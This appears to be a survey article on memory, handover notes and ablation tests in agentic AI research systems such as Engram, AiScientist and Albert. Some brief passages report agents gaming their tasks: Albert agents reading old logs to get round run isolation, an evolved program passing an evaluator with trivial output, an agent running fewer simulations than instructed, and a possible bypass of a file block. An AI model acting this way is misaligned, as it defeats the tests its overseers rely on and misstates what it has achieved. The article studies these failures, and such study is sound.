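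The middle level separates ideas that failed from ideas the agent never properly tested. In one run, Camyla had to outline the optic disc in photographs of the eye. A proposal to divide the image more finely in complex areas first scored 0.6095 for overlap with the correct outline, below the baseline of 0.7142. The diagnosis found that the coding agent had used a fixed grid instead of the proposed adaptive one, so a lesson drawn from that score alone would have wrongly ruled out the proposal. With the adaptive grid, the score rose to 0.7988 and then to 0.8191, the best of the run.

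Gao and colleagues compared the three levels with giving the agent the raw logs, using five datasets. Camyla beat the best existing network on four datasets with the levels and on two with raw logs. Its average gain in overlap was 1.85 percentage points with the levels and 0.47 with raw logs. But one dataset, where the gain was 18.58 points with the levels and 8.35 with raw logs, accounts for more than the whole difference. Judging by these figures, the raw-log version did better on average over the other four. The comparison did not include a version with no memory.

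*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents ML-Master 2.0, an agent with layered memory modeled on a computer's caches, where a small, fast store holds what the processor needs now and larger ones hold the rest. The agent works in phases, in each of which it plans several directions, tries them in parallel and then summarizes the results. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of removing one layer at a time on the 22 easier MLE-Bench competitions. The full system won medals in 72.7 per cent of them.

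| Layer | What it holds | Medal rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | All plans so far, and the code and output of the current phase | 22.7% |
| Knowledge | A summary of each finished phase | 59.1% |
| Wisdom | Advice from earlier competitions | 54.5% |

Removing the layer in the first row also stopped the agent from revising its code in response to results, so that row doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. In the second row, the agent kept everything in raw form instead of summarizing it, and won 13 medals instead of 16. On one competition, the context peaked at about 70,000 tokens with summaries and more than 200,000 without them. Each version had only one run, so a difference of three or four medals is suggestive but uncertain.

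*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two stores and makes no separate call to write lessons. (It is unrelated to MLEvolver, the harness by Tam and colleagues.) The developers compiled the first store, a fixed guide to suitable models for each type of task. The second records the plan, outcome and analysis of each valid trial during the run. The agent searches this second store with a draft of its plan when planning and with the error message when debugging.

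The search ranks the records twice, once by shared words and once by similar meaning, and combines the two ranks:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{\alpha}{k + r_{\text{lex}}(d)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{k + r_{\text{vec}}(d)}$$

Here *r*<sub>lex</sub> is the rank of record *d* by words and *r*<sub>vec</sub> is its rank by meaning. α sets the balance between them, and *k* limits the advantage of a very high rank. With α = 0.5 and *k* = 60, for example, a record that comes third in both lists scores 0.0159, while one that comes first in one list and fortieth in the other scores 0.0132. The formula favours records that rank high in both searches, which helps when an error message shares words with many unrelated failures.

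Removing both stores cut the number of medals on the 22 competitions from 18 to 15, or from 81.8 to 68.2 per cent. Du and colleagues then removed the stores one at a time on nine competitions. The full system won six medals, and it won four without the guide and four without the trial records. It won three without another feature, which has the agent review the latest trials on its own branch when progress stalls. These recent trials seem to have helped at least as much as what the agent retrieved from either store.

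*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent a memory of research directions and another a memory of experimental methods. After each project, a third agent updates both memories. It summarizes the directions behind the three best-ranked ideas, and marks a direction as failed if no code ran within the budget or if the new method did worse than the baseline. It also uses the experiments to extract one strategy for preparing data and one for training models.

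The ablations cover only the memory of promising and failed directions. A language model compared the full system's ideas for 30 research questions with those from reduced versions. Without that memory, the ideas lost on novelty in 80 per cent of comparisons and on feasibility in 83 per cent. Removing only the failed directions mainly hurt feasibility, and removing only the promising ones mainly hurt novelty. The model judged written proposals, so these results don't show that the full system's ideas would have led to better experiments.

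Lyu and colleagues report that code ran successfully 34.4 per cent of the time before the system had built up its memory of methods and 44.6 per cent afterwards, averaged over four stages of work. At the stage where the agent implements its own new method, the rate rose only from 20.3 to 21.6 per cent. The other three stages, which include building the first version and tuning settings, must therefore have gained about 13 points each on average. Stored methods seem to have helped much more with routine work than with implementing new methods.

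### Stores of ideas

Besides lessons on how to carry out trials, a system can store ideas to help the model decide what to try. The AI Scientist, the early system that keeps an experimental journal, shows the model its earlier ideas before it proposes each new one, so it can avoid repeating them. Each entry contains a plan and the model's own ratings of how interesting, novel and feasible the idea is. The system then searches the published literature and drops ideas that are too close to existing papers, since an idea that is new to the model may already have been published.

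Ratings like these are hard to compare, because a model may give one idea a 7 and, on another day, give a weaker one an 8. Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), instead ranks biomedical hypotheses in a tournament. Its agents propose hypotheses, debate them and refine the stronger ones. EvoScientist also ranks ideas in a tournament, and Lyu and colleagues argue that the ranking stays stable even when individual judgements are unreliable.

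Both tournaments use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two ideas have ratings *rᵢ* and *rⱼ*, the expected chance that the first wins is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

An idea rated 100 points above another has a 64 per cent chance of winning a comparison between them. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more when the result was unexpected. The judge only has to decide which of two ideas is better, but the final ranking still reflects opinion, and an idea can reach the top before anyone has run an experiment on it.

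Camyla ranks its proposals by results. Each proposal has an average quality *Q*, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for a result equal to the baseline. Until a trial beats the baseline, the harness works next on the proposal with the highest value of

$$Q_i + 1.5\,\max(0,\,1+Q_i)^3\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i}$$

where *nᵢ* is the number of trials the proposal has had, and *N* is the number of proposals plus the total number of trials. The second term is a bonus for proposals with few trials, but the cube makes it shrink quickly when results are poor. Starting a new proposal has a value of 1.5√*N*/(1 + *K*), where *K* is the number of existing proposals. Once a trial beats the baseline, the harness stops using these values and always builds on the best program so far. In an invented case with three proposals and five trials, none of which has beaten the baseline, the values would be:

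| Option | Trials | Average quality | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 2 | −0.05 | 1.16 |
| Proposal B | 2 | −0.5 | −0.32 |
| Proposal C | 1 | −0.2 | 0.89 |
| A new proposal | 0 | None yet | 1.06 |

The harness continues with A. If the next trial of A leaves its average unchanged, A's value falls to 0.91 and the value of a new proposal rises to 1.13, so the harness starts a new proposal. B is unlikely to get a third trial. The rule could therefore abandon a good idea after two faulty implementations, and comparing each proposal with its code helps guard against that.

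When Gao and colleagues replaced the rule with equal turns for every proposal, Camyla beat the baseline on three of the five datasets instead of four. Its first success on a dataset came after an average of 9.5 trials instead of 4.8. Camyla also shows the model a list of accepted proposals that it must not repeat, but Gao and colleagues did not ablate this list separately.

### Carrying lessons to new tasks

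Most of the evidence so far concerns lessons that a system learned and used on the same task. The systems from Tam et al. and Wei et al. start each task with an empty library, and Camyla starts with an empty one for each dataset. MLEvolve's guide to models applies to new tasks, but people compiled it. Its benefit shows that general advice can help on a new competition, but doesn't show whether a system can write such advice itself.

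ML-Master 2.0 provides the most direct test. Zhu and colleagues filled its top layer by running the system on 407 Kaggle competitions that are not in MLE-Bench. After each one, a model summarized the history in a short text about useful models, data preparation and settings. When a new competition begins, the harness compares its description with the stored ones and adds the advice from every sufficiently similar competition to the first prompt. The system won 16 medals in 22 competitions with this layer and 12 without it.

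Kaggle competitions are a favourable case for reuse because they share a format and many call for the same kinds of image classifier or tabular model, so a good starting point for one often suits another. A library from 407 competitions is also far larger than most research groups could build for their own problems.

EvoScientist carries both of its memories from one research goal to the next, but the evidence for its ideas comes from a language model's preferences. Wang's small test on related equations used measured results. In that test, records of failures carried over better than records of successes, so the type of lesson may matter as much as the similarity of the tasks.

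Transfer can also do harm if a lesson from one task misleads the model on another. Wei and colleagues identify this risk, called negative transfer, but leave it to future work. Average results can hide it. ML-Master's gain of four medals is a net figure, so the old advice may have lost medals in some competitions while gaining more in others. The merged lesson about parentheses failed within a single task, where conditions had barely changed, and a lesson from another task can be wrong in more ways.

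Old advice probably does more damage when the prompt imposes it more firmly. In a competition to identify diseases in apple leaves, ML-Master retrieved advice recommending a vision transformer, a common type of image model. The agent also tried a larger network of another type, ConvNeXt, and in its summary of the phase it called that change the decisive factor. It could depart from the old advice because ML-Master offers such advice as background to the first prompt. The instructions that Tam and colleagues use, by contrast, require the model to follow any lesson it has picked.

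## Passing the record between agents and runs

A stored lesson can help an agent start a new task, but an agent that takes over an unfinished task also needs to know which results looked doubtful, which experiments are still running, and what the previous agent meant to try next. The latest code doesn't show this, so the previous agent has to write it down before its session ends, and the new agent has to find those notes and decide how far to trust them.

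In November 2025, Anthropic described a simple handover for coding agents that work over many sessions. In the first session, the agent lists the features the finished program needs, marks them all as failing and starts a progress file. In each later session, it reads the file and the git history, works on one feature, tests it, commits the code and updates the file. The agent's instructions let it change a feature's status but not delete or reword the feature, so it shouldn't finish the job by shortening the list.

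A research project can't start from a complete list of this kind, because each result changes what is worth trying next. A research agent therefore also has to pass on the reasons for its choices.

### How Engram's agents take turns

Engram, the system with an archive and a digest, runs a series of agents on one problem in computer-systems design. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to overcome a weakness in Glia, the group's earlier system. A Glia agent does all its experiments and analysis in one long session, and its reasoning gets worse as the context window fills. Running several independent agents and keeping the best result gives each a shorter session, but every agent has to rediscover the same things.

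Each Engram agent starts with an empty context window and goes through four steps:

1. It reads the digest, which has an entry from each earlier agent, and searches the archive.
2. It states a plan and says whether this continues an earlier approach or starts a new one.
3. It edits a working file, runs the program in a simulator and analyses the result. Its instructions ask for at least ten simulations.
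4. It ends with a summary of its work under fixed headings.

The harness finds the summary by its heading and adds it to the digest. Agents can read the digest and the archive but can't change either, so a later agent can dispute an earlier entry but not delete it. The template also includes a note that later agents may retry a failed approach with a different implementation, which makes it less likely that one bad attempt will rule out a whole method.

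Karimi and colleagues print one entry from a task called multi-cloud multicast, in which a program must copy a large dataset from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. Agent 7's program had cut the cost to about $755. Agent 8 tried to route data through network links that cost only $0.02 per gigabyte. The result cost $1,045.86, no better than the simplest baseline, because the cheap links didn't connect to the regions that needed the data.

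Agent 8 recorded this explanation and recommended a small optimisation model for choosing among the few cheapest paths. It also warned that it had overwritten Agent 7's better program in the working file and told the next agent to copy the old code back. Without that warning, the next agent could have started from the worse program without realising it.

The entry also shows that a fixed format doesn't guarantee thorough work, since Agent 8 had run two simulations instead of ten. Later agents can check an entry's claims against the archive or repeat the experiment. Agent 7, for example, retested a routing rule that Agents 1 and 3 had called ineffective, and abandoned it too. Repeating experiments protects against wrong verdicts but uses some of the simulation budget.

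### Engram's results

Karimi and colleagues compared Engram with Glia and three program-search systems: FunSearch, OpenEvolve and Evolution of Heuristics. Evolution of Heuristics has the model write down the idea behind each program. Each system had ten runs of 100 simulations, and all systems in a comparison used the same model.

The table shows the average best cost on multi-cloud multicast, where the best published human design costs $626. The first column gives results for a model whose prompt included a hint to treat the task as a mathematical optimisation problem. The second gives results for a stronger model without that hint.

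| System | o3, with the hint | GPT-5.2, no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Engram | $664.8 | $622.5 |
| Glia, best of four agents | $705.8 | $623.5 |
| FunSearch | $718.5 | $1,050.3 |
| OpenEvolve | $728.0 | $816.9 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | $782.2 | $712.0 |
| One agent | $902.6 | $666.4 |

With o3, Engram beat Glia, whose agents shared nothing with one another, by $41. With GPT-5.2, Engram was only $1 ahead of Glia, and a single agent trailed both by more than $40. For the stronger model, using several fresh agents seems to have mattered far more than passing knowledge between them. Both systems may also have been close to the lowest possible cost, which would hide any further benefit from passing on knowledge.

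Engram also came first on the two other tasks that included Glia. On a task about designing rules for sending requests to several copies of a language model, Engram's rules gave an average response time of 24.2 seconds, compared with 25.7 for Glia's. That lead of about 6 per cent matches Engram's lead on multicast with o3. On a task about reordering database tables so that a model can reuse earlier computation, Engram scored only slightly higher, with 0.721 to Glia's 0.719. Karimi and colleagues compared Engram only with OpenEvolve on six more tasks, and Engram had the better average on four, one of them by only 0.954 to 0.953.

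A multicast run using o3 cost about $30 in model fees with either Engram or Glia, and $6.67 with OpenEvolve. Karimi and colleagues gave the systems equal numbers of simulations because testing a real computer system usually takes longer than calling a model. When simulations are quick and cheap, OpenEvolve could run about four times as many trials for the same money.

### What the digest and archive contributed

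For the ablation, Karimi and colleagues varied what passed from one agent to the next, again on the multicast task with o3 and the hint.

| What the system carries forward | Average best cost |
|---|---|
| Digest and archive (the full system) | $664.8 |
| Digest only | $667.3 |
| Archive only | $682.0 |
| The best code only | $700.3 |
| One agent's running summary of its own session | $765.7 |
| One agent's full session | $902.6 |

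Passing only the best code to a series of fresh agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between a single agent and the full system. It also did $65 better than a single agent that summarized its old context to make room. Most of the gain therefore came from restarting with an empty context window.

The digest and archive together saved another $35. Removing the digest raised the cost by $17, while removing the archive raised it by less than $3, which could easily be due to chance.

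This seems to conflict with the LabBook ablation, where looking up exact records mattered much more than keeping notes. The results may differ because LabBook's model can lose a good program unless it looks up the code. An Engram agent runs many experiments in one session and seems to inherit the working file, which usually contains a good program. It would need the archive mainly when something goes wrong, as when Agent 8 overwrote the better code.

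*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* describes a run in which the digest may have helped. The run had reached a cost of $772 when an agent tried to rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The cost rose to $1,104, and the next attempt failed too. A later agent kept the idea but considered fewer network links, which made the problem small enough to solve, and the cost fell to $644. A search that kept only high-scoring programs would probably have dropped the idea after the first attempt.

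The article credits the digest, because it preserved the reason for the failed attempt. But the agents were also instructed in the task prompt to use this kind of formulation, and in their standing instructions not to give up on an optimisation method when it first failed. Results got worse when Karimi and colleagues removed those standing instructions. The task prompt can't be the whole explanation either, because OpenEvolve used the same prompt and, with o3, never moved to this kind of formulation.

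### Project files in AiScientist

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system designed for projects such as reproducing a published paper from scratch within 24 hours. It is different from The AI Scientist. An orchestrator agent decides what to do next and calls on specialist agents to read the paper, plan the work, write the code or run the experiments. A specialist starts every call with an empty context, even if it has done the same job before, so handovers happen throughout the run.

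The specialists leave their work in shared files under rules that Chen and colleagues call File-as-Bus. Each file has a fixed purpose, a designated writer and a rule for how it may change.

| File | Written by | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the paper | Reading specialist | New versions, with old ones kept |
| Ordered task list | Planning specialist | New versions, with old ones kept |
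| Code and setup scripts | Coding specialist | Direct edits |
| Implementation log | Coding specialist | Additions only |
| Experiment log | Experiment specialist | Additions only |

Suppose an experiment reaches a lower accuracy than the paper reports. The experiment specialist adds the result and a suspected cause to its log, and sends the orchestrator a short summary. The orchestrator calls the coding specialist, which opens the log, corrects the code and records what it changed. The orchestrator doesn't need to read the full log because it works from the summaries and a map of the available files. The harness updates this map after every call. If a summary omits an important detail, the next specialist can still find it in the log.

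With the model GLM-5, AiScientist averaged 33.73 out of 100 on PaperBench, compared with 22.58 for the better of two simpler agents. It won medals in 81.82 per cent of the 22 competitions in MLE-Bench Lite, the easier subset of MLE-Bench. ML-Master 2.0, the system with layered memory, won medals in 65.15 per cent with the same model.

### Why the two losses differ

When Chen and colleagues removed File-as-Bus, the PaperBench score fell by 6.41 points to 27.32, and the medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite by 31.82 points to 50 per cent.

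The paper describes the reduced system only as AiScientist without File-as-Bus. Its specialists must still have had some way to pass on code, because the share of valid submissions hardly changed. They probably lost the persistent analyses, plans and logs, along with the map and the rules for writing to these files. The ablation therefore tests these parts together and can't show which of the logs, map or write rules mattered most.

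The loss was 19 per cent of the original score on PaperBench and 39 per cent on MLE-Bench Lite, and much of the difference comes from the scoring. PaperBench gives partial credit for writing the code, getting it to run and matching the published results, so an agent can earn points from a first attempt that it never improves. MLE-Bench Lite counts medals, and a submission just below the bronze threshold earns nothing. The fall from 81.82 to 50 per cent is 7 medals out of 22, which could result from a modest drop in quality across many competitions.

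The tasks also differ in how much they reward repeated improvement. Without File-as-Bus, the system won about as many bronze medals but fewer silvers and golds, and fewer of its results beat the median human competitor. Chen and colleagues conclude that the files help mainly in later rounds, when agents need to build on earlier experiments. The steady number of bronze medals is weaker evidence than it looks, because some results may have dropped from silver to bronze while others dropped from bronze to no medal.

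The analysis of PaperBench runs fits the same explanation. Without the shared files, higher-scoring runs had many more coding and experiment steps than lower-scoring ones. With the files, higher-scoring runs had fewer experiment steps and more checking. The agents may have needed fewer new experiments because they could reuse earlier results.

The size of the MLE-Bench Lite loss is also uncertain. The reduced system scored 9.09 points above AIDE, a margin that matches the AIDE score of 40.91 in the first version of the paper by Chen and colleagues. That AIDE score seems to come from a single run, while the current version averages three runs and gives AIDE 34.85. A six-point difference is far too small to explain a loss of almost 32 points, but the true loss could be several points larger or smaller.

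### Seventy-four cycles in 23 hours

In its longest published example, AiScientist worked for 23 hours on a competition to detect insults in online comments. It completed 74 cycles of changing and testing its solution, 18 of which set a new best score. The score is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen insult above a randomly chosen harmless comment. It rose from 0.903 to 0.982 on the validation data, which the agents used to choose between solutions.

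For competitions, the system also keeps candidate submissions in a folder and lists them in a registry, according to the project's code page (RUCAIBox, *AiScientist*, 2026). The page reports 78 cycles over 24 hours in what appears to be the same run.

In the example, the agents kept improving a solution for most of a day. But Chen and colleagues report no matching run without the shared files, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on them.

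### Several writers and separate branches

Engram's agents work one at a time, and each AiScientist file has only one kind of specialist writing to it. Systems that let several agents edit the same file need further protection. If two agents open a shared plan, each add a line, and each save the whole file, the second save erases the first agent's line. A lock prevents this by making the second agent wait until the first has finished, but an agent that crashes while holding the lock can leave the others waiting. A log that agents can only add to avoids most of these conflicts, and the specialists in the runs by Ning and colleagues share such a log.

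In Épi, the system that set 120 mathematical records, each line of work has its own git branch with code, tests and notes. An agent that abandons a branch records its reason and leaves the branch in place, so an agent can reopen it in a later session. At the end of a session, the agent writes a handover note on the current state and the next steps. The next session starts with this note and relevant lessons and dead ends from the long-term store, and the agent can open the files they refer to. Huang and colleagues keep experiments running between sessions, so the new session may begin with results that weren't available when the agent wrote the note.

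Épi also has a different model review the work. The reviewer gets the score history, the approaches tried and the resources used, and checks whether this evidence supports the agent's account of its progress. Later sessions can read the review, so they don't have to rely only on the outgoing agent's own account.

For shorter tasks, Huang and colleagues built Épi-turbo, a lighter version that keeps one session going and writes a handover note only when that session has to end. They also turned off the independent review, because its overhead outweighed its benefit on short tasks.

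Using the same model, Épi-turbo had a total score of 53.96 on 30 optimisation tasks, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 51.21. Épi-turbo's model cost was 64 per cent of Codex's. Épi-turbo scored higher mainly because it wrote faster programs, although Codex found the better solution more often. The median Épi-turbo task took about 22 minutes of research, so the result is weak evidence about long projects. It does suggest that regular restarts like Engram's aren't necessary when the work fits comfortably in one session.

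Agents can also share results without sharing a workspace. In AgentRxiv, which Schmidgall and Moor introduced in 2025, separate automated labs read one another's research reports. The labs don't edit the same project files, so they avoid overwriting each other's work. But a report may leave out code, settings or failed experiments, which another lab would then have to reconstruct.

### When to compress, and in what form

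An Engram agent summarizes its work at the end of its turn, while the session is still in its context. The summary can therefore include the reason for each experiment, but the agent can't predict which details later agents will need. Keeping the archive makes a poor summary easier to correct.

Albert, a multi-agent system, postpones this step until space runs short. Rowstron and Chadha built it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, and describe it in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Albert explores simulated worlds with invented scientific laws and tries to work out what the laws are. One agent makes the first observations, a second proposes hypotheses, a third chooses which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment.

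Albert has two streams of memory. The raw log contains recent measurements, tool calls and reasoning, and the knowledge base is a technical summary of older work. The agent that proposes hypotheses reads both. A fifth agent, the Chronicler, moves older material from the log into the knowledge base, but only when the log or the number of tokens approaches the context limit.

A short run therefore never loses detail to a summary. In a longer run, the Chronicler can see which early observations turned out to matter, but it has to summarize experiments that other agents planned and ran. Rowstron and Chadha list information lost in summaries as one possible cause of failure, though they did not test whether compressing earlier would work better.

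The form of the record matters as well as the timing. Albert's knowledge base is free technical prose, while Engram's summaries have fixed headings with prose underneath. The headings make a missing part easy to notice, and the prose lets an agent record things the designers didn't foresee. Agent 8, for example, put its warning about the overwritten program under its recommended next steps. AiScientist gives each file a fixed purpose, so a specialist can find a diagnosis or a plan without searching one long document.

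### Passing advice to a new run

Rowstron and Chadha also tested whether advice from one run of Albert could help the next. Albert had to find the proportions of 40 ingredients that made the best simulated alloy, and it lost points for each experiment after the first 15. After a run, it could save general advice, such as repeating a promising measurement in case it was a lucky error. A filter removed exact ingredient values so that later runs could not copy the answer.

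Across 50 runs for each model and version of Albert, neither the saved advice nor the ability to write code consistently improved scores. The advice may still have shortened some searches. With GPT-5.4, the version that could write code averaged about 35 experiments without the advice and about 22.5 with it. General advice may have added little to what the models already knew, because the filter removed the details that a model could learn only from earlier runs.

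In early tests, some agents got around such limits. When the harness left old logs or shared folders accessible, they tried to read about previous attempts instead of working out the laws from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha wanted to know whether a model could discover the laws for itself, so a run that borrowed from an earlier one no longer counted as an independent attempt, even though reading old logs would be right in an ordinary research project. They now isolate the runs and let advice pass between them only when testing its effect.

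## Testing whether the record improves the search

A search that keeps a full record can find a better program even if the record did not help. The model might have found the same program through fresh attempts, or by editing the best version without seeing the other trials. To measure what the record contributes, researchers need to compare at least two searches that differ only in what the model can read about earlier trials.

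### What a fair comparison needs

A sound test has roughly these steps:

1. Use the same model, prompt, starting program, evaluator and search space (the set of solutions the evaluator will accept) for every version.
2. Give every version the same budget, counted in whatever is scarce, such as evaluations, model fees or hours.
3. Run the full system alongside a version that lacks only the record.
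4. Add a floor of independent samples, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone.
5. Check that the version without the record can't reach it by another route.
6. Repeat whole runs, and re-evaluate the winning programs before comparing them.

The prompt needs to be the same across the runs being compared, because the effect of advice in it can be mistaken for an effect of the search method. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve on circle packing with its standard prompt, which contains expert hints, and with a plain description of the problem. ShinkaEvolve matched its published packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. The same hints made two simpler methods perform worse.

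The unit of the budget matters because a prompt that includes earlier programs uses more tokens than one that doesn't. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. On average, these systems used 5.7 times as many tokens per new program as independent sampling did. Researchers who allow both methods the same number of programs therefore give independent sampling about a sixth as many tokens. When each evaluation takes an hour of training, though, the number of programs is the better unit.

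Oved and colleagues also checked the winning programs. In ordering database transactions, AdaEvolve appeared to do five times as well as independent sampling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator had accepted it. When they excluded such programs, AdaEvolve's lead fell to 2 per cent.

Repeated runs are especially important for a search with a record, because each trial depends on the ones before it and one lucky find early on can affect everything after it. A run of a thousand trials is therefore closer to a single observation than to a thousand independent ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, the same group, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), ran the three systems forty times each on five tasks. On a task about copying data between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three from a single run, but the highest score when they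 took the best of all forty runs.

The test should also compare final scores, not just measure how well the memory component works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and found that improving one layer of an agent system often fails to improve the end result. A harness might retrieve the right old trials and still produce no better programs.

### An ablation of the shared record

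Ning and colleagues tested their record on Parameter Golf, where a lower score means a better language model and the starting score was 1.0810. They compared four versions over 200 trials each. Three had the shared record but organised the agents differently, and the fourth had specialist agents without the record.

The agents in that fourth version received the stripped prompt described earlier, which included the best program and its score but no history of other trials. They lost the tools for opening and comparing old code, but kept their role instructions and the background notes on the task. Each agent could still see the results of its own trials within a session. The test therefore measures only the value of the shared history beyond the best program.

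| Agents | Shared record | Improvements | Best score | Gain, as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | Yes | 16 | 1.0731 | 100% |
| Ten identical agents | Yes | 10 | 1.0745 | 83% |
| One agent | Yes | 14 | 1.0754 | 71% |
| Ten specialists | No | 3 | 1.0774 | 46% |

The first and last rows differ only in the record. With the unrounded scores, the share of the gain lost without it is

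$$\frac{1.077413 - 1.073142}{1.0810 - 1.073142} = \frac{0.004271}{0.007858} \approx 54\%$$

The search without the record stopped improving after trial 75, though it ran for 125 more trials. Only two of its ten specialists produced any improvement, compared with eight when they had the record.

Agents without the record proposed almost as many different ideas as agents with it, but far fewer of those ideas worked. Ning and colleagues grouped the proposals by their wording and calculated an effective number of distinct ideas, which was 135 with the record and 122 without it. In both versions, 2 per cent of proposals were near-duplicates.

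### How much one fact could explain

Many of those ideas failed because they exceeded the time limit for evaluation. The rules allow 600 seconds, and the best program already used nearly all of it, so even a little extra work at that stage could put a trial over the limit. Agents in both versions knew the rule, but only the list of recent trials showed how close the current program was to the limit. The share of trials that ran over was 19.0 per cent with the record and 61.5 per cent without it.

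These percentages amount to 38 overruns with the record and 123 without it, leaving 162 and 77 trials within the limit. About one in 10 of the trials within the limit improved the score with the record, and one in 26 did without it. If the agents without the record had also kept 162 trials within the limit and improved the score at the same one-in-26 rate, they would have made about six improvements instead of three. By this estimate, the extra overruns account for only about 3 of the 13 additional improvements made with the record. The estimate is rough, because three improvements are too few to give a reliable rate, and an agent that knew about the shortage of time would also have proposed different changes.

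The run with ten identical agents supports the same conclusion. They had the record but still broke the limit in 59.0 per cent of trials, almost as often as the specialists without it. Yet they made 10 improvements and achieved 83 per cent of the largest gain. The record must therefore also have helped in some way other than keeping trials within the limit, unless the difference came from chance or from how the agents divided the work.

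This run also shows that timings in the record don't ensure that agents respect the limit. Of the three versions with a reported overrun rate, only the one with both the record and specialist roles kept that rate low.

A simple extra test would show how much of the record's benefit comes from the current program's evaluation time alone. The harness could withhold the record but add one line to each prompt giving that time. If this restored most of the lost gain, a short status report would do nearly as well as the full record on this task. Ning and colleagues did not run this test.

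### Blocked files and single runs

Agents often read the record files through the shell, so those without the record in their prompts could still have found the same information on disk. The two versions would then have differed much less than intended, so the harness rejected any shell command that named one of these files.

The block may have been incomplete, because Ning and colleagues describe it as applying to shell commands, and the agents also had separate tools for reading and searching files. The prompt told the agents that earlier results were unavailable and that they should not look for them through the shell. If some agents read those results anyway, the test would understate the value of the record, because the version without the record would still have had some of its benefits.

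The greater weakness is that each version was run only once. The result for the version with specialists and the record came from the first 200 trials of the 900-trial search, rather than from a separate run. All three versions with the record beat the one without it, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but without repeat runs we can't tell how much each version's result would vary.

Other parts of the harness can also have a large effect. An earlier run with a single agent, an older harness and different prompts improved the score by only 0.00122 in its first 91 trials, whereas the search without the record improved it by 0.00359 by trial 75.

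Repeating the test would take a lot of computing time. Each trial uses eight GPUs for up to 20 minutes, so a run of 200 trials takes up to about 530 GPU-hours. Running each of the two main versions five times would take up to about 5,300 GPU-hours.

### Two simple baselines

The other approach is to compare a system that has an elaborate memory with something much simpler. Gideoni and colleagues did this with two baselines, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. The second generates programs in batches. For each program in a new batch, it shows the model three programs from the previous batch, with their scores. It chooses the three at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. In the mathematical tests, each batch had 20 programs, and the method started afresh after ten batches.

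The two baselines, conditioned sampling and independent sampling, were compared with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, at $20 per problem. All three methods used the same plain prompt. Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four.

| Problem | Better result | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Conditioned |
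|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
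| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All three methods tied on two problems, probably because they had reached the best result the setup allowed. On the other seven, conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while independent sampling beat it on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling was therefore about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling was somewhat worse.

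The two baselines also form a small test of memory, because they use the same model and budget and differ mainly in whether the model is given earlier programs. Providing them led to a better result on four problems, a worse one on two, and a tie on three. This modest advantage came without any attempt to choose useful programs.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because testing all three methods cost more than $70 each time. To save money, Gideoni and colleagues also cut the number of archived programs that ShinkaEvolve showed the model as inspiration from four to two. But they adjusted some of its other settings to improve its results, and Robert Lange, who helped create ShinkaEvolve, helped with the runs, so it is unlikely to have been badly configured.

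For independent sampling, repeated runs are unnecessary, because one large pool of programs gives an estimate for every smaller budget. If *c* of the *n* programs in the pool match a target, the probability that a random selection of *k* programs includes at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Gideoni and colleagues drew 2,000 programs for each problem. If two of them matched ShinkaEvolve, a budget of 1,000 programs would have about a 75 per cent chance of including at least one. This calculation does not work for a search with a record, because its later programs depend on the earlier ones.

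### Competitions with a time or trial limit

Conditioned sampling beat AIDE, which keeps its scripts in a tree, on six of ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, and independent sampling beat it on two. The limit was 24 hours per competition. AIDE and conditioned sampling each won five medals, and independent sampling won three.

Earlier programs seem to have been more useful here than on the mathematical problems. Conditioned sampling did better than independent sampling on seven of the ten competitions. But programs for these competitions almost never ran the first time, so under both methods Gideoni and colleagues let the model read the error and repair each program until it worked. Even independent sampling therefore used information from earlier errors within each attempt.

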